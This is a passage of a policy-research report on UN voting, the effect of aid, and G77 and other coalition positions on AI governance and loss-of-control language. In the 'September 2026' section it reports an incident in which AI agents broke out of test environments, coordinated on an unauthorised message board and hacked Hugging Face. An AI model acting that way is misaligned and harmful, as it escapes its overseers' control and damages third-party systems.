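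Pressure may also lead delegations to miss votes. In work on "strategic absence" described by Heraty and Kilby, Morse and Coggins treat a missed vote as suspicious if the same delegation voted on something else that day. Such absences were more common when the great powers disagreed. An absence annoys both sides less than an abstention, because each side can suppose the delegate would have voted its way. Carter and Stone left absences out of their sample, so they underestimated the effect of American pressure if it mostly persuades delegates to stay away. The 72 states that cast no vote on the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 are obvious cases to check for strategic absence.

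### Chinese loans

China gives less conventional aid than the United States and lends much more on commercial terms, which makes it easier to infer whether its lending changes votes. If China lends for profit, its loans shouldn't go mainly to political friends, so any later shift in votes is harder to attribute to existing friendship.

*Hidden Strings Attached?* (Räss, Ren and Wagner, 2022) studied commercially oriented finance, which it describes as the dominant form of Chinese aid. It found that this finance led recipients to align with China in the General Assembly, but only under certain conditions. China's more generous aid appears to be political from the start. *Strategies of a Rising Power* reports earlier work by Axel Dreher and co-authors, which found that foreign aid proper was far more politically motivated than commercial finance. This more generous aid is therefore the most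 likely to be a payment for votes, though it is also where such payment is hardest to prove.

Other studies point in the opposite direction. *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment* used African countries' votes from 2000 to 2020 and found that Chinese lending reduced political support for China, while trade and direct investment increased it. Debt may cause resentment, but the method is weak. The instrument for lending was Chinese debt as a share of the borrower's economy, which is nearly the same thing as the lending itself and so probably has the bias it was meant to remove.

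Oliver and Jungdahl (2021), in *Measuring the Influence of China's Belt and Road Initiative*, compared votes and opinion polls over time and concluded that China's relative influence appeared to be declining despite its investment abroad. They suggest that American intelligence analysts may overestimate how much influence this investment brings. In the Pacific islands, where Western governments worry about Chinese influence, China did not reward countries for voting with it at the UN between 2000 and 2014.

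These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most G77 members already vote with China most of the time, so Chinese money has little room to increase their agreement with China. A study of Africa could find no gain because governments there already voted with China before they received the loans. The samples also cover different regions and different kinds of finance. Still, about as many studies contradict the claim that China has bought the G77's votes as support it.

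Votes may be the wrong thing to measure. *Strategies of a Rising Power* argues that China is especially likely to target states that chair regional organisations, because a chair can shape the agenda. The same argument applies to AI. The main civilian AI texts passed without a vote, and the G77 negotiates through its chair and a few delegates who act for it. A donor that wanted to remove a paragraph on loss of control would gain more by influencing the person drafting the text than by influencing thirty other delegations. None of the voting studies could detect this kind of influence.

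### Aid, equipment and the ITU

The studies above concern the General Assembly and the Security Council. None covers the ITU, where donors can offer telecommunications equipment, which is more relevant to that body's work than budget support. Chinese firms build telephone networks across Africa and Asia, often with loans from Chinese state banks. The minister who signs for the equipment may also be responsible for the country's ITU delegation, whereas different parts of a government usually handle aid and General Assembly votes.

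The 2012 Dubai conference can't show whether loans led countries to sign the new telecommunications treaty. Most G77 members signed it, China supported it, and many of those countries had bought Chinese equipment. But the treaty also offered them things they wanted for their own reasons. And because one conference provides only one observation per country, a researcher can't add country constants to control for lasting differences between countries.

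A proper study would follow the same countries over several conferences. It would need every telecommunications loan, grant and equipment contract, with the date of signature, lender, supplier and terms. It would also need the signatures and reservations from each ITU treaty conference, the co-signature lists on regional proposals, and the few recorded votes. The dates matter most. Influence is a reasonable guess if a country starts co-signing Chinese proposals soon after a loan, having shown no interest before, but if the co-signing came first, the loan may have been a reward or unrelated.

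*Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) examines whether donors change their aid when recipients change their votes. It uses the International Whaling Commission, where two fixed groups of donors have opposed each other over a single issue for three decades. In most organisations, the agenda keeps changing and the coalitions change with it. The ITU falls somewhere in between. Its members have disagreed over how far governments should control the internet for long enough that a similar study could use that dispute as its single issue, but the proposals vary more than votes on whaling do.

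Such a study couldn't use elections, because the ballots are secret. Donors can't check how a country voted either, so they have little reason to offer aid in exchange for a vote in an ITU election.

### After the American cuts

Most of the evidence on American aid predates the cuts of 2025. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January, announced in March that it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, and closed the agency in July, moving what was left to the State Department. The United States also withdrew from several UN organisations and cut its funding to others, according to IGCC, a University of California research institute. Carter and Stone's sample ends in 2001 and that of Dreher and colleagues in 2002, so neither study can show what happens when a donor withdraws on this scale.

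In theory, aid cuts could affect votes in two ways. If countries voted with the United States because they received aid, those that lost the most should since have voted with it less often. If they did so because they feared losing aid, the effect depends on how much they still receive. A country that has lost all its aid no longer has this reason to vote with the United States, while one that kept its health programme may be more careful than before about voting against it.

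The cuts could make a good natural experiment, because the administration cancelled programmes quickly and for reasons that often had little to do with the UN. Researchers could compare votes before and after the cuts in countries that lost a large share of their aid and in similar countries that lost little. But American votes changed in the same period, which by itself lowered almost every country's agreement with the United States. Researchers would therefore get a cleaner comparison from repeated resolutions on which the United States voted the same way before and after than from yearly averages of agreement.

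A House bill, the United Nations Voting Accountability Act of 2025, would tie the remaining aid more firmly to votes. It would prohibit most assistance to any country that voted against the United States on a majority of recorded votes in the latest session (congress.wiki, 2025). The United States opposed 90% of the resolutions that passed by vote in 2025, so nearly every recipient would have failed this test. A government far below 50% agreement would gain nothing by changing its vote on one AI resolution. Only the handful of countries near that threshold would have a reason to consider it.

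Carter and Stone's model supports the same conclusion. A threat to cut aid works if the country believes that its vote will affect whether it keeps the aid. After 2025 a government could lose its aid however it voted, and it might reasonably conclude that its votes had little to do with the loss.

### Computing power as the new offer

While ordinary aid has shrunk, offers of AI help have grown. In September 2024 China announced at the UN an action plan on AI capacity-building, with training programmes for developing countries. The same month the United States and eight American technology companies promised more than $100 million for AI access and skills abroad. In July 2025 the Trump administration took a more commercial approach and set up a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries.

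Offers of data centres with American or Chinese chips could change governments' interests as well as their votes. A grant for a road doesn't change a government's opinion of AI, but hosting a data centre gives it a stake in the rules, because a clause that let inspectors into data centres would then apply on its territory. Some G77 members that would once have had nothing to lose from strict rules on advanced AI may therefore come to oppose them without being asked.

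An AI supplier also keeps its leverage longer than a donor that builds a clinic, because the donor can't easily take the clinic back. The supplier can cut off access to a model or cloud service overnight, and chips need replacing and, if American, often require an export licence. But much of what is on offer belongs to private companies, which want customers and may not care how those customers vote at the UN. A small country can also bargain with competing suppliers, or download Chinese open-weight models, which anybody can run without permission.

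This argument is based on incentives and is not evidence that an AI offer has ever changed a vote. Testing whether AI offers change votes would be harder than testing whether aid does, because governments report aid in dollars to international databases, but there is no equivalent for training places, cloud credits or favourable treatment on an export licence.

Zambia's behaviour suggests caution about assuming that aid changes votes. In 2024 it joined China in launching a group of countries at the UN to promote AI capacity-building. Two years later it still abstained on Russia's AI resolution, because money was missing for poorer countries to attend the next UN dialogue. Paying for those delegations would cost far less than a data centre and might do more for a clause on loss of control, if only because the people voting on it would have been present when it was discussed.

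### How many votes could aid move?

The only close vote on AI so far came in November 2026, when the Second Committee approved Russia's resolution by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. How many of the 79 yes votes could the United States, which voted no, have changed by tying rewards and threats to the vote?

Carter and Stone's figures allow a rough estimate. For resolutions the United States opposes, they calculate how a typical aid recipient behaves under different political systems:

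| Recipient | Chance of punishment if it opposes the US | Chance of reward if it supports the US | Chance it supports the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong autocracy | 2.8% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Mixed regime | 4.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Democracy | 7.8% | 13.7% | 9.7% |

Support means voting no or abstaining, because Carter and Stone count an abstention as agreement with the United States. Support rises by 5.4 points from the first row to the second, as the incentives become more believable. It rises by only 2.6 points from the first row to the third, even though the incentives are stronger. Carter and Stone attribute this smaller rise to democracies' greater dislike of American positions. In this example, 2.6 points counts as a small effect and 5.4 as a large one.

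The model evidently cannot be used to estimate how recipients would vote without incentives, because that case is too far from its data. With no chance of reward or punishment, the published equation gives a probability of support of about 0.3% on every important vote, including the popular resolutions that the United States votes for and about 96% of recipients support.

The other assumptions are generous to the United States. They are that all 133 voting members of the G77 take part and have aid to lose, that 76 of them vote yes (the most the published count allows) and 57 do not, and that the American offer has the same effect on them as a move down the table.

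One way to apply the effect is to add the percentage points directly. An extra 2.6% of 133 states is about 3 votes, and 5.4% is about 7. But Carter and Stone's model works on odds, and a push of a given strength moves more states when a group is evenly split than when nearly all of it is on one side. The odds of a G77 member not voting yes were 57 to 76, or 0.75. The small effect multiplies the odds by 1.41 and the large one by 1.87:

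| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of not voting yes | 0.75 → 1.05 | 0.75 → 1.40 |
| G77 members not voting yes | 57 → 68 | 57 → 78 |
| Votes moved, using odds | 11 | 21 |
| Votes moved, using percentage points | 3 | 7 |

If 11 supporters switched to no, the vote would be tied at 68 and the resolution would fail. If they abstained instead, it would pass by 68 to 57, and even with 21 extra abstentions it would pass by 58 to 57. Under generous assumptions, aid could therefore have decided this vote, but only if governments switched from yes to no, which is a harder favour to grant than abstaining.

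More realistic assumptions give smaller numbers. China, Cuba, Iran, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies don't depend on American aid. If Washington had leverage over half the group, the odds method would give about 6 votes for the small effect and 10 for the large one, and the resolution would still pass even if all ten voted no. Russia or China could also make offers. If Chiou and colleagues are right about the model, the true effect might be smaller than any of these figures.

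Eleven votes would cost about $175 million in 1996 dollars if each cost $16 million, roughly the value of a year on the Security Council. Assembly votes should be much cheaper, so money would not be the obstacle.

A clause on loss of control could be more exposed to aid pressure than a whole resolution, since fewer states tend to vote on single paragraphs and each changed vote would therefore count for more. Whether aid would help or hurt the clause depends on the donor. The United States has opposed even a UN panel that only assesses AI, so if it used aid to influence a vote on such a clause today, it would more likely try to remove the clause than to keep it.

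## What the G77 and other coalitions ask for on AI

The G77, a coalition of developing countries, gave at least eleven speeches to the UN on AI governance between January 2025 and July 2026, and none mentions misalignment, loss of control or catastrophe. Such speeches show which priorities a coalition will declare in public, but are a poorer guide to what its members would accept in negotiations.

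### The July 2026 statement

In Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting that resolution 79/325 created. Uruguay, speaking for the group in the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". (The group gives nearly all its speeches this title, so only the dates tell them apart.) Uruguay made four requests:

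1. Make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, and extend it from training courses to universities, research centres and regulators.
2. Put into practice the voluntary financing options that the Secretary-General had set out for capacity-building.
3. Use the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical cooperation, not only to exchange views.
4. Get the scientific panel, the Dialogue and the UN agencies to work together, so that evidence leads to practical support.

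None of these requests would require anything of the companies and governments that build the most advanced systems. Uruguay used the word "risk" only once in the speech, as a verb, when it summarised the panel's preliminary report as finding that AI "risks reinforcing existing inequalities" unless poorer countries get sustained investment.

Uruguay also asked for full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", a government's freedom to choose its own rules and development path. For most members this probably means not having to copy a European or American AI law. But the same principle would give any government, including China's, a reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

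The group does support human oversight, which Uruguay called essential along with transparency, accountability and safeguards against bias. In a speech two months earlier, on 13 May, the G77 asked for oversight "especially in areas that directly affect the rights and well-being of individuals". That suggests an official who can overrule an algorithm's decision on a welfare claim, rather than the ability to stop an advanced system that is evading its operators. A sponsor could, however, draft an oversight clause broad enough to cover both.

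The group's support is conditional. In July Uruguay said that the principles needed "concrete support" so that all countries could implement them. In May it had said more bluntly that talks on accountability and oversight make sense only alongside efforts to close the technological divide. The group is announcing its issue linkage in advance. It will discuss controls on AI if the same negotiation delivers money, technology and skills.

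### How far up the scale the group would go

The eleven speeches contain something relevant to each of the five steps used earlier to rank catastrophic-risk provisions, although the group never directly addressed how to rank such provisions.

| Step | Closest G77 position | Likely attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the danger | AI brings "profound risks", but the examples are inequality, bias, surveillance and cultural loss | No visible objection |
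| 2. Assess it | A scientific panel should report every year on capabilities, risks and policy gaps | Support |
| 3. Common standards | Developing countries must help write them and be able to apply them | Conditional |
| 4. Prohibit conduct | No general position; measures that restrict technology flows "must be carefully examined" | Depends on who loses access |
| 5. Verify | AI should be "verifiable" and companies accountable, with full respect for sovereignty | Unclear |

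In May the group objected to rules that would "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". That objection would apply directly to a requirement that every state set up its own testing institute. A testing requirement for only the largest models would cost Lesotho or Bolivia nothing, because it would apply to a handful of laboratories, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Sponsors could avoid much of the conflict by wording the threshold so that it clearly exempts countries without such laboratories.

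On 8 May 2026, Uruguay said on behalf of the G77 that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". This commits the group to the view that company promises are not enough, which advocates of binding safety rules also argue. But "systemic" probably referred to harms across society rather than AI systems escaping control, because Uruguay went on to speak of discrimination, bias and exclusion.

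### What has moved since 2023

G77 leaders met in Havana in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, and adopted a declaration on science and technology. The declaration did not mention AI, according to *Havana declaration* by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory based in Geneva. By January 2025 the G77 had a position on AI, but it was mostly the group's older position on the digital divide, with complaints about a lack of connectivity and skills.

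The February 2025 speech is the most specific about science. In it, the G77 asked for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and suggested an explicitly open-ended list of topics: five on opportunities, two on governance and one on risks. The risk topic reads in full "Potential risks of emerging systems", which is broad enough to include loss of control and almost any other risk.

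A month later the G77 wanted the panel and the Dialogue to keep their focus on sustainable development, and governments to sit in the panel's plenary and elect its leadership. It "strongly" rejected a committee to select the experts. Such a design would have mattered for catastrophic risk because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a similar procedure for the AI panel would have let any government, including the United States and China, negotiate over a finding on loss of control.

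The G77 joined the consensus in August 2025 even though it didn't get the government-run plenary it wanted. It said it had been flexible but would not compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. Its decision shows which demands it was ready to give up.

Since then the group has asked for more than access. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, the G77 spoke of "technological autonomy", and in January 2026 it wanted developing countries to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities". Members that succeed would have their own laboratories to protect from strict rules.

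The G77 began to address companies in its speeches in April 2026, when it listed topics it found missing from the Dialogue's agenda. These included financing, a proposed Global Fund on AI, the environmental impact of data centres, the effect of sanctions, and the accountability of the private sector and technology platforms. In May it complained again that a few countries and corporations control most AI capabilities, and it asked for stronger accountability. This attention to companies is the most promising change for anyone who wants limits on leading developers, although the group's reason for it is concentration of power.

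### The grievance

The group's insistence on taking part in AI governance has a factual basis. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them and only seven were party to all. Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025) traces both the scientific panel and the Dialogue to that report's recommendations.

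The figure is slightly less damning than it seems, because one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven, and another came from the G20. Even so, 118 countries make up 61% of the UN's members, and the seven initiatives included the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Twenty-eight countries signed it, including China and eleven current G77 members: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The other 121 of the 133 voting members of the G77 and China had no part in the text, so when wording on loss of control comes up at the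 UN, many of them see it as something other countries agreed.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly in September 2026 that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Lesotho had warned in December 2025 that "smaller nations risk being sidelined" (UN Press). A government could want a say in the rules because it wants them stricter, so neither remark is an argument against strict rules.

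### Regional groups, BRICS and China

Most other coalitions of developing countries start from the same position as the G77. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists minimising risks as one of five focus areas, alongside benefits, capabilities, investment and cooperation. African governments also make a bargaining argument that is less common in the G77 as a whole. In September 2026, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both tied their claims on AI to the minerals they supply, which in the Congolese case meant cobalt for AI infrastructure.

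The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) lists "security and safety" among the seven principles in its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024). But the guide is voluntary and is meant for organisations that design or use ordinary commercial AI. In the talks on the Global Digital Compact, ASEAN shared the theme of closing digital divides with the G77, small states and even the EU, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*.

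Saudi Arabia spoke for the League of Arab States at a briefing by the UN's scientific panel in June 2026. The United Arab Emirates endorsed that statement and the G77's, then said it would add a few points "which have not been covered yet". The priorities it listed included improving safety and the responsible use of AI (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026). The Emirates apparently felt it needed to raise safety separately, though most of its speech was about energy, water and people with disabilities.

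Small island states have pressed for common rules on AI more than for any specific provision. A treaty that binds other countries appeals to states with few diplomats and no AI industry. In September 2025, Mauritius wanted governments to negotiate a global architecture for "safe, secure, ethical, and inclusive" AI, and the Solomon Islands backed a framework for responsible use, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 4 of UNGA80*. Barbados called unregulated AI a significant risk and has since offered to host the panel's second meeting in person.

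BRICS foreign ministers said in September 2025 that AI should serve "for good and for all", under UN governance that respects national policies and sovereignty, as SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports. In May 2026 they could not agree on any joint statement because members were divided over the war in Iran, so India published a chair's statement instead, reproduced in *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). Disputes unrelated to AI can therefore keep a coalition from issuing a joint position on it.

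China has gone further on control of AI than the G77 and China has as a group. President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. This is a complaint about American export controls, and it resembles the G77's warning on technology flows. When China promotes the initiative to developing countries, it emphasizes capacity-building instead. Its diplomats told a group of friendly states that capacity-building has "long been a cornerstone of global AI governance", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

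China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. President Lula da Silva said in February 2026 that Brazil had taken part in the initiative, which he described as focused on developing countries. He added that no such forum could replace the UN. China's own proposal mentions human control, so China is probably not the reason G77 speeches omit the phrase. But a general phrase addressed to developers is easy to accept, so its inclusion is little evidence of whether China would accept inspectors.

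### September 2026

The general debate of September 2026 was the most likely occasion for G77 members to talk about losing control of AI. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel published a brief on the incident just before the debate. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) summarises the brief's warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

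Xinhua reported that 128 delegations raised AI, more than spoke on climate change or human rights. This shows that governments find AI important, but the published totals don't sort the speeches by the risks they named, so we can't tell how many governments fear losing control of it. The UN's summary said that "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent themes, but "control" could mean people controlling machines or a few companies controlling everyone else.

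Jahangir and Hendrix collected the positions of eleven governments outside the West and China, eight of them G77 members. In the passages they quote, five of the eight (Bangladesh, Barbados, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, India and South Africa) mainly wanted access, a say in the rules or room for their own AI industry. Two resisted regulation or alarm about AI, and Pakistan took a middle position. These eight speeches show that the group has no single view on limits, though journalists chose them and they aren't a representative sample of its 133 countries.

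| G77 member | Date | Position in its own name |
|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | Sep 2025 | Binding universal standards for the use of AI |
| Bahrain | Sep 2025 | An international convention on AI development |
| India | Feb 2026 | Visible, verifiable safety rules; clear human values in AI |
| Brazil | Sep 2026 | Regulation of AI and big technology companies |
| Pakistan | Sep 2026 | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but no "gatekeeping" |
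| India | Sep 2026 | Each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem |
| Nigeria | Sep 2026 | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| Argentina | Sep 2026 | No pre-emptive regulation; limited liability for companies using AI agents |

India appears twice because its emphasis depended on the occasion. At the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi used the best-known illustration of misalignment, a machine told only to make paper clips that goes on making them at the expense of all the world's resources. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) reports that he wanted a "glass box" instead of a black box, with safety rules that people can see and verify. Seven months later, his foreign minister stressed national goals and partnerships with the global South. The two positions are compatible, since a government can worry about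 misaligned AI and still refuse to let foreigners decide how it develops its own.

Lula's speech in New Delhi was more typical of the G77. He listed autonomous weapons, disinformation, abuse of women and children, and insecure work among AI's dangers, and said that when a few control the algorithms and infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in September he accused technology companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries". Lula and someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI could support many of the same rules for that race.

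Pakistan's position at the Security Council is probably the most useful to a negotiator, because it shows both openness to slowing frontier AI and a condition for doing so. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, accepted that calls for a slowdown deserve attention but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He might be satisfied by a limit on the leading laboratories that also guaranteed other countries access to those laboratories' existing models, but he would not be satisfied by one that froze every country's position, with the United States and China in front.

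Nigeria and Argentina are harder to win over. Nigeria objected to a discussion dominated by danger when AI could also improve health care, education and farming. It signed the Bletchley declaration, so it has accepted language on control before. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to governments having any power over AI innovation, and capacity-building money wouldn't address his objection.

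The bluntest refusal in New York came from the United States, which is not in the G77. President Trump said the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

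The most specific proposal for controls came from two European countries, Finland and Norway, which launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. *A Call for Control* asks for tests before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards an international institution, which mostly fall on the third step of the scale. By Norway's count, 22 leaders supported it at launch, so even if all of them came from the G77, at least 111 of the group's voting members had not supported it by then. The significance of their absence depends a good deal on how many were invited and how long they had to respond.

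Civil society groups sometimes ask for more than governments do. Two networks, which together include 71 groups from developing countries, asked the July Dialogue for a global moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They also want AI innovation to follow the precautionary principle, which favours caution where the science is uncertain (Lean, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, 2026). Campaigners in the South evidently support some bans, but not the same ones as campaigners focused on catastrophic risk.

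The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) suggests a more practical way for the G77 and the Europeans to agree. The think tank repeats the G77's language on development almost word for word, then asks that developing countries help set "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks" and build institutions able to test and verify AI systems. The G77 would see funding for such institutions as capacity-building, and the Europeans would see it as progress on safety.

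### What the silence means

The G77 works by consensus, so its speeches include only what members agree on, and they contain almost nothing about limits on frontier AI. This common position can hide the views of individual members. Kenya signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and negotiated for the whole G77 during the eight months of talks on the panel, yet the group's speeches from those months do not mention control or alignment. Members sometimes express dissatisfaction openly. In September 2025 the Maldives thanked the chair for consensus on that year's ministerial declaration and praised its paragraphs on climate and debt, but also voiced a regret (Naeem 2026, *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*).

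The G77's silence on loss of control could still mean opposition, but its readiness to object to other proposals is a reason to doubt that. In the March 2025 speech alone, it rejected a selection committee, rejected building the Dialogue out of existing meetings, and opposed high-level reviews of either body. If it considered any mention of loss of control unacceptable, the eleven speeches would probably contain some hint of that. This inference is weaker if the drafts never mentioned loss of control, because the G77 would then have had no wording to object to.

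The G77 had an opportunity to discuss safety at the session of 13 May 2026, which was partly about "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but it used its time on the subject to talk about sovereignty, compatible rules and participation in standard-setting. Safety therefore looks like a low priority for the group. With small delegations and a long list of economic demands, it may well leave to others a danger it regards as remote and caused by other countries.

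All eleven speeches also predate the panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027, more than seven months after the brief came out, so timing would be a weaker explanation for another silence there.

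## What happened to risk language in the UN's negotiated AI texts

Between March 2024 and December 2025, the General Assembly adopted five texts that deal at least partly with civilian AI: resolution 78/265, led by the United States; resolution 78/311, led by China; the Global Digital Compact; resolution 79/325, which set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue; and resolution 80/173, a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. The first four do not mention misalignment or loss of control, and nothing reported about the fifth suggests that it does.

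Either states cut such language or nobody proposed it. Comparing drafts could show which, but the UN normally publishes a draft resolution only when its sponsors submit it, and by then they have usually settled the wording. The United States and China negotiated their resolutions before that point. For the other three texts, pairs of ambassadors released successive drafts: Sweden and Zambia for the Compact, Spain and Costa Rica for 79/325, and Albania and Kenya for the WSIS review. These drafts can show when a phrase disappeared, but seldom who wanted it removed. Each pair included a member of the G77, so developing countries helped draft all three texts.

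Another way to look for missing language is to compare each text with what its sponsors had already said elsewhere.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

In November 2023 the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about problems in controlling the most capable AI models. Four months later the General Assembly adopted the United States' own resolution, 78/265, without any such warning. In it, governments recognised that badly designed or misused AI could widen inequality, undermine human rights and "increase the potential risk for accidents". An accident could be anything from a wrong diagnosis to a catastrophe, so this wording does not reach the first step of the scale, which is naming the danger.

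Other clauses in 78/265 are stronger but concern different dangers. The Assembly encouraged governments to promote the testing of AI systems before deployment. It also called on them to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions of campaign groups, cites the resolution in support of prohibitions and moratoria. The resolution partly supports that position, because it asks states to stop using some kinds of AI and no government forced a vote on it. But the criterion is harm to human rights, and each state applies it for itself.

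The resolution also promotes human oversight, but in the same everyday sense as the G77's speeches. Its examples include reviewing automated decisions and offering people redress.

The United States may have dropped the Bletchley wording during the negotiations, or it may never have included it. It wanted a text that every member could accept, and it built the resolution, including the title, around sustainable development. If it left out frontier risks because it expected most of the Assembly to care about development, the G77 influenced the text without asking for any deletions. The difference in scope could also explain the omission, since the Bletchley Declaration was about the most advanced models and the resolution was about AI in general.

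China also left out of Resolution 78/311 the language on human control that it had used in its October 2023 initiative. The resolution, which the Assembly adopted the following July, is about capacity-building, and none of its main requests concerns control. China chose that subject, so the omission is hard to attribute to other states, though the choice was surely meant to please developing countries.

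### The Compact, the panel and the WSIS review

Governments came closest to naming a catastrophic danger in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, where they recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". Because the text does not specify these risks, they could be mass unemployment as easily as loss of control over AI.

They also committed to "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Less than a year later, resolution 79/325 included the phrase as a topic for the Global Dialogue, as a UN programme page shows. Language on oversight stayed in the texts from the American resolution through the Compact to 79/325, and it became a little firmer because the later texts dropped the examples about automated decisions. This is evidence against the view that a majority of developing countries will strip out anything that isn't about development.

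The scientific panel is a clearer example of risk language surviving negotiation. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had recommended a panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with extra reports when new risks emerged. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly kept the yearly assessment, and the panel also publishes shorter thematic briefs. The provision therefore stayed at the second step, assessment. States could accept it easily because the word "risks" doesn't commit them to a view about which risks are serious.

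The advisory body dropped verification, the fifth step, before governments started bargaining. It thought that states might one day need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but only if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, so it did not recommend creating one yet. Independent experts made that judgement, though they probably considered what governments would accept.

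The G77 gave up its demand for a plenary of governments to run the panel. According to the United Nations, Denmark, speaking for the EU when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, said the bloc had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence. This mattered a year later, when the panel wrote about control of AI in terms that governments might not have approved.

The Assembly adopted the WSIS review by consensus on 17 December 2025 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, told the Dialogue that paragraph 86 of the review asks UN agencies to map AI capacity-building programmes and fellowships, look for gaps and report back to the Dialogue (United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, transcript). At the same session, a UNESCO official counted 623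 initiatives at 66 UN bodies and said only 87 involved more than one body.

| Text | Who held the pen | Closest wording to loss of control | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Risk of accidents; testing before deployment | Below first |
| 78/311, July 2024 | China | None in its main requests | Below first |
| Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | Risks "not yet fully known"; robust human oversight; plan for a panel | Second, in general terms |
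| 79/325, August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica | Yearly assessment of risks; robust human oversight | Second, in general terms |
| 80/173, December 2025 | Albania and Kenya | None reported | Apparently below first |

### What the mandates leave out

The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. Resolution 78/265 already had this limit in March 2024, so the United States at least accepted it, but no public record shows who first wanted it. The limit spares every state with an advanced military, above all the United States, China and Russia, but also India and Pakistan.

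The systems that cause most concern come from private companies and are plainly civilian when they are built, so the limit to civilian AI doesn't explain why the texts omit loss of control. The limit would cause more trouble on the higher steps. If states agreed to let inspectors into data centres that train civilian AI, a government could keep them out of a data centre by declaring it military. In *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the Dialogue's opening session, Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledges the problem. He says the Dialogue is about civilian AI but that "AI does not respect that line", because armies use the same models and chips.

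The second limit is that the panel's work has to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a formula long associated with the UN's climate panel. The AI panel can report that nobody has a reliable way to control a certain kind of system, but it can't tell governments to ban that system until somebody does. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in their first report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

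In practice the boundary is not very strict. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the panel lists continuous monitoring, incident reporting and more independent third-party assessments among future needs. A government that wanted common standards, the third step, could start from that list.

The climate panel isn't allowed to prescribe policy either, but its findings go to governments already negotiating under a climate treaty. There is no such treaty for AI. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) points out that the Dialogue lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. A warning from the AI panel therefore won't lead to negotiations unless a government acts on it.

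### What the panel reported

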